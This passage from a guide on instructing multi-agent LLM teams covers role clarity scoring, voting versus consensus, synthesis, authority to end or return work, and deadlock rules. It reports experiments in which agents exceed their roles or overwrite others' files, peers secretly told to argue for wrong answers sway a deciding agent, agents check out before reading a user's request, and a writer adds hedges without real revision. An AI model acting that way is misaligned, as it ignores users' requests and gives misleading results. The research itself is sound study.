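When assignments are fixed, the other agents can't take over from a slow one, so the wait is longer, as the last row of the table shows. Agents with nothing left to do may also keep talking. In one run with Gemini, an agent repeatedly offered its help and congratulated a colleague on each finished task, and 45% of the replies achieved nothing. The author can add "When your tasks are done, report it once and stop", and let one named agent reassign unfinished work.

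Overwriting is also common in larger projects. Li and colleagues classed 213 of their 804 failures, or 26.5%, as concurrent writes, more than any other subcategory. In 120 of these, an agent overwrote the deliverable itself.

Giving each agent its own copy of the files prevents immediate overwriting, but somebody has to combine the copies later. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of 747 pairs of pull requests that coding agents had produced at overlapping times. The merge failed with a text conflict for 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that changes can also be incompatible without touching the same lines. It distinguishes integration conflicts, which appear after the changes exist, from authority conflicts, in which two workers claim incompatible rights over the same part of the software.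 Authority conflicts exist before anyone writes any code, so whoever writes the instructions can often prevent them by naming one owner.

### Measuring whether agents keep to their roles

An author can check permissions by looking in the trace, the full record of the run, to see which agent edited which file. Whether an agent kept to its role is harder to measure. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this.

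A language model converts each role description into a vector, and does the same with everything each agent wrote. The number sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vector for what agent i wrote and the vector for role description j. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. These numbers form the matrix S, in which row i shows how closely what agent i wrote resembles each role description.

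The softmax function then turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(sᵢⱼ) = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much softmax exaggerates the differences within a row, and a smaller τ exaggerates them more. The role clarity matrix is

M = softmax(S) − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If softmax matched every agent entirely to its own role, softmax(S) would equal I and M would contain only zeros. The Frobenius norm ‖M‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures how far the team is from that ideal. The role clarity score is 1/(1 + ‖M‖), so higher is better.

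Take two agents with similarity 1 to their own role and 0 to the other's, and set τ to 1. Softmax turns the row (1, 0) into (0.731, 0.269). Every entry of M is therefore 0.269 or −0.269, which gives

‖M‖ = √(4 × 0.269²) ≈ 0.54

and a score of 0.65. The norm is not 0 even for this clean separation, because softmax never produces an exact 0 or 1. A smaller τ brings it much closer: at τ = 0.1, the norm is about 0.0001.

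Zhou and colleagues include τ in their formula but don't report its value. It must have been below 1, because with τ = 1 even the most extreme similarities (1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere) give two agents a score of only 0.81, and the paper reports scores of up to 0.91. Scores calculated with different values of τ are not comparable.

Two agents score exactly 0.5 if the behaviour of each resembles both roles equally, because every entry of M is then 0.5 or −0.5. This always happens if their role descriptions are identical, whatever the agents do. The score therefore also depends on how different the descriptions are.

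Zhou and colleagues used the measure to train two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for two roles in ChatDev, a simulated software company where agents often exceeded their roles. They trained the models on conversations in which both agents had kept to their roles. One version of the training also penalised low role clarity.

| Model | Cases in which an agent exceeded its role | Role clarity score |
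|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 46.4% | 0.53 |
| Qwen, trained without the penalty | 10.6% | 0.52 |
| Qwen, trained with the penalty | 8.4% | 0.91 |
| Llama, original | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Llama, trained without the penalty | 0.0% | 0.53 |
| Llama, trained with the penalty | 0.2% | 0.85 |

Training on good examples produced most of the improvement in the agents' conduct but barely changed the score. Adding the penalty then raised the score a lot, with little further change in conduct. A low score is therefore weak evidence that agents are exceeding their roles. An overall measure of software quality also rose after training with the penalty, from 0.677 to 0.691 for Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 for Llama. Zhou and colleagues don't report quality for the models trained without the penalty, so the examples alone may have caused this improvement.

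The score also can't detect when an agent exceeds its permissions. A chemist agent that rewrites the patent agent's claims while discussing only chemistry would still resemble a chemist. Most authors will find the trace more useful.

### Whether to divide the work at all

Even with clear roles and owners, agents have to make many small choices that nobody assigned. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, argues that this makes parallel work fragile because actions "carry implicit decisions" that can conflict. In Yan's example, two agents build a clone of the game Flappy Bird. The one assigned the background misunderstands and makes something that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the other makes a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both agents the full context helps, but the bird and the background can still have different visual styles because neither agent sees what the other is doing.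 Yan therefore recommends using a single agent in one continuous thread by default.

The risk of a mismatch grows quickly with the number of unstated choices. Suppose the bird and the background depend on five shared choices that nobody stated, such as the art style and the scale. If each agent again picks the likelier of two options 80% of the time, the two agents will agree on any one choice 68% of the time, but on all five only about 15% of the time (0.68⁵). A single agent making both parts may choose badly, but it can use the same choices for both.

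The main reply to Yan is that agents have nothing to disagree about if their parts of the task share no choices. Anthropic's research system, a team of agents, found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the search, while a single agent failed. On Anthropic's internal research test, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent. But Anthropic warns that teams are a poor fit for work in which agents need the same context or depend on each other a lot.

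According to Anthropic, agents can research two different markets in parallel, or work separately on two software components with an agreed interface. It recommends keeping the planning, writing and testing of a single feature together, because these tasks share too much context. In one experiment, agents with the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens, the units of text that models process, on coordination than on the work itself.

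By 2026, Yan had also narrowed the objection. Cognition still sees little practical use of agents that write in parallel, but reports good results when one agent writes and others advise or review.

Recent measurements suggest that dividing software work among agents helps, but usually only a little. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. In longer runs on three hard programs, the researchers told the main agent to give each subagent its own module. Compared with a single agent, the team finished 16.2 points higher on a tool that displays differences between files, 0.6 points higher on a tool that compresses style sheets, and 20.4 points lower on a compiler. Each program had only a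 few runs, so these differences are rough, but they fit the view that dividing a program into modules helps when the modules are separable and can break the program otherwise.

Lyu and colleagues also found that better instructions can give a single agent much of the benefit of a team. On hard tasks, telling one GPT-5.6 Sol agent to examine the original program's behaviour before writing anything achieved most of the gain from subagents at a fraction of the cost.

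Someone still has to assemble the results of independent tasks. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code assigned 20 agents to write separate commands for a program, with their own files and a shared interface. The main agent assumed the agents had two hours and waited for all 20 to finish, but the whole run was limited to 40 minutes. Eighteen agents never reported back, and the final program lacked some of its commands and passed 92 of 440 tests. The main agent needed a deadline after which it would stop waiting and work with the results it had.

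The claims and the specification of a patent application depend on many of the same choices, such as how to name the compound family and how broadly to define it, so one agent should draft both. The search for older patents and the check against the laboratory records are much easier to give to other agents, because each produces a list that the drafter can use. An author who still wants several drafters should first settle the compound names, definitions and scope in a short document and give it to every drafter.

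## Stating how the agents' opinions are combined

When one agent drafts and several others comment, many of the comments need no rule for combining them. If the chemist corrects a melting point and the clinical research scientist adds a missing dose, the drafting patent agent can make both changes. A rule is needed when comments conflict, and an instruction such as "combine the reviewers' views" does not specify how to resolve the conflict.

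Suppose five reviewers rank three wordings of the main claim. Wording A covers the whole family of compounds, B covers half of it, and C covers only the two compounds the company has tested. Two reviewers rank them A > B > C, two rank them C > B > A, and one ranks them B > A > C.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares four voting rules, under which agents choose among finished answers, and three consensus rules, under which they revise a shared answer until enough of them accept it. The table applies all seven to the five reviewers and adds synthesis, in which one agent reads every view and writes the result.

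| Rule | How it works | Result for the five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | Each reviewer votes for one wording, and the most votes win | A and C tie with 2 votes each; B gets 1 |
| Ranked voting | Each reviewer gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third | B wins with 6 points; A gets 5 and C gets 4 |
| Approval voting | Each reviewer approves as many wordings as it likes | B wins if everyone approves two; A and C tie if everyone approves one |
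| Cumulative voting | Each reviewer divides a fixed number of points among the wordings | Depends on how the reviewers spread their points |
| Majority consensus | The reviewers talk until more than half accept one wording | Nothing until three agree |
| Supermajority consensus | The reviewers talk until more than 66% accept one wording | Nothing until four agree |
| Unanimous consensus | The reviewers talk until all accept one wording | Nothing until five agree |
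| Synthesis | One agent reads the rankings and reasons and writes the claim | A, B, C or a fourth wording |

Any of the three wordings can win. B wins under ranked voting, and it would beat either A or C by 3 to 2 in a direct contest. Plurality voting ties A and C, so it needs a further rule. If that rule is a second vote between A and C, A wins 3 to 2 because the fifth reviewer prefers it to C. If the patent agent breaks the tie and wants a narrow claim, C wins. C can also win under cumulative voting. Suppose each reviewer has ten points, the two who favour C give it all of theirs, and the other three give 6 to their first choice and 4 to their second. C then gets 20 points, A gets 16 and B gets 14.

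An odd number of reviewers rules out ties in a plurality vote only if there are two options and everyone votes. It is also safer to state the required number of agents than a percentage, which can mislead. In a team of three, two agents make up 66.7%, so "more than 66%" requires only two agents, the same as a simple majority, while "more than two thirds" requires all three.

### Voting against consensus

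Researchers use many rules to combine agents' opinions. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which agents debate, 20.6% of studies have the agents talk until they all agree, 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments, and 5.2% use a weighted vote.

Kaesberg and colleagues tested which rule gives the most correct answers. Three agents with different expert personas, all running on the same Llama 3 model, discussed questions from six tests. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA mainly require knowledge, while SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (questions that take several steps) and MuSR (long murder mysteries) mainly require reasoning. Under the consensus rules, each agent agreed or disagreed with the previous message, and the discussion stopped once enough of them agreed. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds before voting.

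The table gives average scores for the small model (8 billion parameters) and the large one (70 billion). "Alone" means a single agent reasoning step by step. The voting averages exclude approval voting.

| Test | Small, alone | Small, voting | Small, consensus | Large, alone | Large, voting | Large, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
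| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

With the small model, voting did 13.2 points better than consensus on the reasoning tests, and consensus did 2.8 points better on the knowledge tests. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend voting for reasoning and consensus for knowledge.

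The table only modestly supports this advice. Two thirds of voting's lead on reasoning comes from MuSR, where the small model failed to follow the prompt under consensus. The large model followed it, and the gap on MuSR disappeared. With the large model, voting leads by 4.4 points on reasoning, entirely because of SQuAD 2.0, and consensus leads by 0.7 points on knowledge. The agents also talked for longer under voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus, so the merging rule may not explain the whole difference.

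On MMLU, approval voting ended without a decision in 59% of discussions because the agents tended to approve everything, which produced ties. The first agent's answer was then used as a fallback, so most of the results that the paper reports for approval voting on this test came from the fallback rather than the vote.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, reached a different recommendation. They gave teams of three agents 264 questions about whether an article of the Japanese Civil Code supports a given statement. Their consensus rule required unanimity but accepted a supermajority when time ran out. They compared it with ranked voting on four models:

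| Model | Best single-agent method | Consensus | Ranked voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better than voting for the models with 30 billion parameters or more, but worse for those with 8 billion. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the choice between them depends on how capable the model is.

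The two recommendations partly conflict. The Civil Code questions require reasoning about a supplied text, so *Voting or Consensus?* would recommend voting, yet the two larger models did better with consensus. The small Llama 3 model did better with consensus on all three knowledge tests, and the 70-billion-parameter model did 13.5 points better with voting on SQuAD 2.0. Neither result fits a rule based on size. The evidence for that rule is also thin, since it rests on four models and differences of 2 to 4 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is not clearly larger than Qwen3-8B.

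In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) made a cleaner comparison by applying several rules to the same debates. The best rule varied with the test, the model and the number of agents, and the differences were often tiny. When five Llama 3.1 agents answered questions from MMLU-Pro, majority and unanimity both scored 47.2%, and a rule that picked the answer with the highest average confidence scored 47.0%. Token use differed much more. The agents wrote about 1,700 tokens per question under the majority rule, 2,600 under unanimity and 5,200 under the confidence rule, which never stopped a debate early.

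One of their rules stops the debate when the answers are concentrated enough. It measures this by their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents that give answer i. H is 0 if all agents agree, and it reaches its maximum, H_max, if they spread evenly over all the options. With n agents, the debate stops when H falls below

H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

and the most common answer wins. For five reviewers and three wordings, the threshold is about 0.80. The first choices in the example split 2–2–1, which gives H = 1.52, so the reviewers would keep talking. A 3–2 split gives 0.97 and a 4–1 split gives 0.72. In this case, the formula therefore amounts to "stop when four of the five agree", which an author can write without any mathematics.

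All these models are much weaker than current ones, so their exact scores are a poor guide to what a new team would achieve. The tests also have correct answers, whereas how broadly to word a claim depends partly on what the company wants. An experiment on exam questions cannot show which rule best serves those wants. An author can reasonably pick a simple rule and put more effort into stating it completely.

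### Early conformity

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that voting helps weaker models because it protects them from early conformity. When weaker agents have to reach agreement, they adopt the first or most popular line of reasoning without checking it. Stronger agents use the same discussion to find each other's mistakes. In one of the paper's transcripts, the first agent misreads an exception in the Civil Code, and the other two immediately agree.

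Agents can also conform in later rounds. On another question, all three agents answered correctly in the first round. In the second, one raised a mistaken objection, the other two accepted it, and the team gave the wrong answer.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of early conformity, because the agents read each other's messages under both rules. One result from Kaesberg and colleagues counts slightly against the idea that early conformity mainly harms consensus. They had every agent write its own answer to StrategyQA questions before reading anyone else's, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.3%. If the idea were right, the consensus rules should have gained the most, but plurality and ranked voting did, and majority consensus hardly improved. However, voting and consensus had done about equally well on this test to begin with, so there was little harm to consensus for the change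 to undo.

A better test would start by running a copy of each agent alone to record its answer. The experimenter would then independently vary whether the agents commit to an answer before or after seeing the others' answers, and whether the team votes or seeks consensus. Every condition would have the same number of rounds, and the models would be different sizes from one family. If early conformity causes the disadvantage of consensus for small models, agents who were right alone should switch when the first speaker is wrong, and small models should do this more often than large ones. Committing first should also remove most of the disadvantage. If the disadvantage remains, something else must be causing it.

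An author can ask for independent first answers without waiting for this test, because doing so takes little effort and seems to help. Kaesberg and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which agents had no discussion and saw only each other's answers from the previous round. This raised accuracy by 7.4% under the voting rules. Telling agents to be more critical raised it by only 1.1%. Letting them share their reasoning but not their answers lowered accuracy by 6.4%.

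Independence seems to matter less by the time agents vote. Kaesberg (2024), in the thesis *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, varied what agents knew when they voted, including whether the ballot was public or anonymous, and found little effect. An instruction to "vote secretly" after a long open discussion therefore probably comes too late to make much difference.

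Agreement is not a good sign that agents have considered each other's arguments. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compared debate procedures on economic events and found that agents referred to their peers most often under one procedure but reached consensus most often under another.

### Letting one agent write the synthesis

A vote needs a fixed set of options, so it suits choosing among three wordings of a claim better than combining three sets of comments on a whole application. For the comments, an author will usually want one agent to write a synthesis, and then has to specify how that agent should treat contradictions.

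*MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for such an agent. The system produces several drafts of an answer, including one from a sceptical perspective and one centred on data. The synthesizer has to identify what the drafts agree on, where they differ and what valuable information appears in only one of them, and then write a single draft. For contradictions, the instruction is to "state them objectively, or choose the side with stronger evidence".

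This is much better than "combine the drafts", but the word "or" leaves the synthesizer a choice. Suppose the chemist comments that a compound is stable for six months, citing a laboratory record, and the clinical research scientist says three months, citing a later trial report. The synthesizer could put both figures in the application, choose six months because the laboratory measured stability directly, or choose three because the trial report is newer. All three options follow the instruction. The paper's description of this step mentions only resolving contradictions by the strength of the evidence, so a reader of the description and a reader of the prompt could expect different results.

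"Stronger evidence" is also hard to judge from the drafts alone. The data-centred drafter is told to support its points with numbers as much as possible, so its drafts may look better supported even when the numbers are wrong. In MAVEN, other agents question the merged draft afterwards, which may catch some of these errors, but they check it against the model's own knowledge, not outside sources. Yao and colleagues did not test other wordings of the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

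An author could remove the choice for the patent team by writing, "If two comments contradict each other, follow the laboratory record that settles the point. If two records disagree, use the more recent one. If no record settles it, leave the passage unchanged and list both comments under 'Open points'." The patent agent still has to judge whether a record settles the point, but it no longer has to decide what kind of evidence counts.

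Bilgin and colleagues made the judgement more explicit by having a judge score each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, such as factual grounding and the handling of counterarguments. An answer wins if it has the highest average score in two successive rounds; otherwise the majority rule applies. With three agents running the small model Phi-4, this method scored 67.2% on MMLU, compared with 60.4% for the majority rule. But the judge was GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, which may account for the gain. On questions about contracts, Phi-4 agents with this judge scored 64.8%, while GPT-5-mini answering alone scored 83.4%. If the agent that merges the opinions is far more capable than the others, it may be better to give it the task directly.

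### How peers sway the agent that concludes

An agent that writes the group's conclusion can also give too much weight to the number of agents on one side, or to how they argue. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* with a representative agent that chose the final answer after reading the answers and reasons of five peers. They secretly instructed some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer.

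The table gives the representative's accuracy in two of the experiments. In one, GPT-4o answered the science and mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. In the other, the reasoning model o4-mini answered questions about people of different races. The text did not contain enough information to answer these questions, so the correct answer was "unknown".

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
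|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 27.8% |

o4-mini almost ignored one or two wrong peers but lost more than 30 points when they became a majority. It did better when the text contained the answer, with 88.4% correct against three wrong peers and 71.7% against five.

Ko and colleagues interpret this as social conformity, like that of people who go along with a group they can see is wrong. The prompts may be partly responsible. One instructed the representative to "gather and integrate the perspectives of all agents", and the question began with an instruction to answer based on the other agents' responses. Neither instruction specifies whether the representative should overrule the majority when it is wrong, so an agent that takes "integrate" to mean "go with most of them" may not be misunderstanding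 it.

The representative also did better than a vote would have. If three of five peers follow their instructions and give the same wrong answer, that answer always wins a plurality vote. As the representative, GPT-4o still chose correctly in 41.2% of those cases, so synthesis can recover a correct minority answer, though not reliably.

The length of a peer's argument also mattered. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by about 10 points on social questions whose text contained the answer when a single wrong peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. In one case, the model rejected several correct one-sentence answers and adopted a wrong five-sentence one, repeating some of its wording. More capable peers were also more persuasive. Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro against three wrong peers that used the same model, and 22.6% when the peers used the larger Qwen2.5 14B.

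Reviewers in an ordinary team aren't told to lie, but those running on the same model can easily make the same mistake. The author can reduce the influence of a response's length by giving every reviewer the same format, such as one sentence and the number of a supporting record. It also seems sensible to tell the patent agent that three reviewers citing the same record count as one piece of evidence. Ko and colleagues tested neither precaution.

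### Writing the merging instruction

A usable instruction first states who contributes. If the patent agent is told to get "the reviewers' views" and one reviewer never replies, it may wait indefinitely or count the missing view as agreement. Human groups have the same problem. Kaesberg recounts a study of a citizens' task force that required a two-thirds majority and failed after some members stayed away strategically. Agents are more likely to run out of time than to stay away on purpose, but the remedy in both cases is a deadline and a minimum number of replies.

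The instruction should also specify whether the reviewers answer before or after seeing the others' answers; independent answers are the better default. It should then state the rule for combining the answers and a tie-break that always gives a result. "Discuss it again" does not, because the reviewers can tie again. Bilgin and colleagues used a chain of fallbacks: if the agents are not unanimous, the majority decides; without a majority, the answer with the highest average confidence wins; and if that is also a tie, the choice is random. The random choice guarantees a result, though an author would rarely want a patent claim decided that way.

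The last element is what happens to minority views. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, unanimous votes of mid-sized models were right about 70% of the time. Split votes, which made up about a quarter of the questions, were right only 48% of the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. A split is therefore a useful warning, which is lost if the agents are instructed to report only the agreed result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending split cases to a human expert.

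Some points should not go to a vote at all. If the laboratory records list two tested compounds, four reviewers who believe there are three should not be able to outvote the chemist. For the wording of the main claim, where a vote makes more sense, the author could write:

"Send the three wordings to all five reviewers. Each reviewer ranks them before seeing any other ranking and gives its reason in one sentence. Count 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, and put the wording with the most points into the application. If wordings tie, use the narrowest. If some reviewers have not replied after ten minutes, count the rankings you have if there are at least three; otherwise, ask the user. Under the result, list each reviewer who put another wording first, with its reason."

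This settles the wording but not who approves the application, which needs its own instruction. With the five rankings from the example, the patent agent would use wording B and list four objections, two from reviewers who wanted a broader claim and two from reviewers who wanted a narrower one.

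## Stating who decides and when the work ends

A vote can put wording B into the patent application, but somebody still has to accept the application as a whole. Authors often cover this with a sentence such as "the lead decides", which can refer to at least four powers:

| Power | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Accept the work as good enough | The clinical research scientist accepts the application |
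| Sending back | Make another agent revise its work | The scientist returns the application because claim 3 lacks support |
| Breaking a deadlock | Settle a point on which others cannot agree | The scientist chooses between a wide and a narrow claim |
| Ending the work | Stop the team, whether or not the work is good enough | The scientist hands over an unfinished application when time runs out |

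An agent with the final say both approves the work and ends it, but the description also has to cover work that must end without approval. If the agent can refuse approval but can't send work back, a refusal leaves the team stuck. If it can send work back without limit, the team may never finish.

### The ChatDev experiment

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) changed who had the final say in ChatDev, a simulated software company. ChatDev's agents work in pairs, and either agent can end the conversation. The chief product officer sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had fully dealt with the constraints on the program.

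The researchers tried two remedies. First, they rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior agent could end a discussion. Then they changed the order of work from a one-way sequence to a cycle. The cycle ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews or the team reached a maximum number of iterations. They tested each version on 32 programming tasks, such as writing a chess game, and on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems.

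| Version | Who could end the work | Success on the 32 tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Either agent in a pair | 8 (25.0%) | 89.6% |
| New role prompts | The superior agent | 11 (34.4%) | 90.3% |
| Cycle | The technology officer, or the iteration limit | 13 (40.6%) | 91.5% |

The gain from 8 to 11 tasks can't be credited to the chief executive's final say alone, because the new prompts also changed other roles. For example, they told the tester to check edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones, which could easily improve a program no matter who ends the discussion. The paper attributes the 9.4-point gain to the final say in one passage and to better role specifications in another.

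The gain could also be due to chance. If two versions had the same true success rate and runs were independent, they would differ by three or more tasks about half the time, and by five or more a little under a quarter of the time. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could be more sensitive.

The chief executive's new prompt grants "the authority to make final decisions and terminate conversations when appropriate", but none of the five revised prompts in the paper forbids the product officer to end a discussion. Granting a power to one agent doesn't take it away from another. Safer instructions would cover both agents: "Only the chief executive may end the discussion. The product officer may suggest ending it."

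In a second experiment, Cemri and colleagues gave 200 mathematics problems to a pair of agents and to a team of three in which only a verifier could end the conversation. With GPT-4, the pair solved 84.75% of the problems and the team of three solved 85.50%, not a statistically significant difference. The pair solved 89.75% when given a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. With GPT-4o, the original pair solved 84.25%, while the team of three and the pair with the clearer prompt each solved about 89%. Giving one agent the sole power to end the work can therefore help, but in this experiment it never helped more than a clearer prompt.

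### What a decider has to know

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides evidence from current models. Each of its agents served a different user, so they had more reason to disagree than the members of an ordinary team.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and the agents shared a budget too small to cover all the jobs. Teams without a lead achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% and 32%. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted at least once was 66% in teams of four but 10% in teams of sixteen.

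Adding a lead improved the result at every team size, whether the lead alone could start and stop jobs or could only advise. With an instruction to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent in the leaderless teams took responsibility for setting priorities.

In another setting, sole control didn't help. Agents arranged a shared food order or a group booking, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The researchers reran cases in which the team had ignored the request:

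| Change in the rerun | Request honoured, Opus 5 | Request honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout until the agent has read all its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it often checked out before the message entered its context. Naming a lead doesn't fix this, because the lead can also act too early. The description should specify what the deciding agent must read first, such as "Before you approve the application, read every comment sent since the last draft." A written instruction is probably weaker than the remedy that worked, which was a block in the software. With written rules against checking out early and overriding each other, the Claude teams improved but still performed well below a single agent serving everybody.

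### Sending work back

Loop-back authority is the power to reject an agent's work and make the agent revise it. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether it improves business reports. Five agents, acting as a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, wrote two reports on each of 43 laptops, one as a hierarchical team and one as a flat team. They used the product's specifications and customer reviews. In the hierarchical team, the manager could return work for revision up to twice. In the flat team, the manager could comment on the work but had to pass it forward. Agachan and colleagues randomly assigned five recent models to the roles and kept the same assignment for both reports on a laptop.

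Five models then judged each report on a scale from 1 to 5. Flat teams scored 4.72 for usefulness and hierarchical teams 4.62. For clarity of writing, the scores were about 4.45 and 4.36. Both differences were small, but the one in usefulness was statistically robust. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens. Both kinds of team reported the laptops' specifications almost perfectly, so a manager had almost no factual errors to correct.

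Before the manager intervened, the hierarchical team's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". When the writer had to revise, the median second draft kept 88% of the first but had about two more hedging words per 1,000. The final hierarchical reports were about as long as the flat ones but contained 53% more hedging words. Agachan and colleagues interpret this as the writer complying without reconsidering, since it softened its claims and added qualifications but left the analysis unchanged.

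This evidence has some weaknesses. A count of hedging words can't distinguish evasion from proper caution, and adding "may" to a patent application or a medical statement is sometimes a needed correction. Two people compared pairs of reports, and one preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 pairs, the other in 7 of 19. The managers' prompts differed in three connected ways, although the paper describes the teams as differing in one authority link. The hierarchical manager could send work back, could depart from the fixed order of steps, and reviewed the whole record instead of only the latest output.

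The power to send work back also seems to cause harm only when managers use it. In 11 runs the manager never sent anything back, and those reports scored no worse than those from flat teams. Each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, though managers may have returned weaker drafts more often.

Agachan and colleagues recommend requiring a revision when a check fails or a section is missing, rather than on the basis of a manager's opinion of the quality. They haven't tested this rule, but it fits their results. It is also compatible with the gain from ChatDev's cycle, since a program is easier to check than a business analysis. In the patent team, "Return the application if a claim has no supporting record" gives the patent agent something to correct, whereas "Return the application if it could be more persuasive" will probably produce longer and vaguer text.

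### Breaking a deadlock

A fixed rule can prevent deadlock, such as "if two agents want the same task, the one listed first gets it." Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, found that such a rule is not always the better choice.

Researchers simulated two to six robots on a grid, each of which had to reach a different goal. When several robots wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of a language model which robot should have it, without consulting the others. If the copies named different robots, they tried once more, and if they disagreed again, the program chose at random. The researchers then repeated every run with a rule that always favoured the robot with the lowest number.

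One of their examples shows how the rule can go wrong. Robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The rule gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 gets G and robot 1 gets H, both arrive within 5 steps.

Across seven models, the runs produced 8,511 conflicts. The table shows how often all the copies agreed on the first attempt and the average number of steps until the last robot arrived.

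| Model | Agreed at the first attempt | Steps, fixed rule | Steps, model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

Judgement was faster on average for every model, including the two that often disagreed. It also reduced the number of runs in which the robots failed to arrive within 100 steps from 37 to 9. However, Llama 3.2 3B reached the best possible result in more runs with the rule (145) than with judgement (135).

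However, the fixed rule was a weak baseline because it ignored the distances. Sinishaw and colleagues gave the models the distances for each option, so a rule such as "choose the robot that lets the last one arrive soonest" would have picked the best option in each conflict without a model. The robots also had the same information and aim, whereas a chemist and a patent agent have different information and responsibilities and may well disagree about who should win a conflict.

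A rule based on what matters to the author can work well even when no one is assigned to decide. In another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, four agents had to merge corrections into a shared program before a deadline that left time for only some of them. Teams without a lead achieved about 80% of the best possible value. Teams achieved 97% when they had the release manager's order of priority and a lead told them which correction to leave out. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well when they had the order of priority, and Sonnet 5 agents did when they were also told to drop the last correction.

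The purpose of the patent team's rule "use the narrower claim and show the user the wider one" is to keep untested compounds out of the draft while letting the user put them back in. A rule like "the agent listed first wins" would settle the conflict arbitrarily.

### Passing a decision to a person or a stronger agent

Escalation means passing a decision upwards. If the description doesn't specify when to escalate, the model follows its own habits, which vary a great deal.

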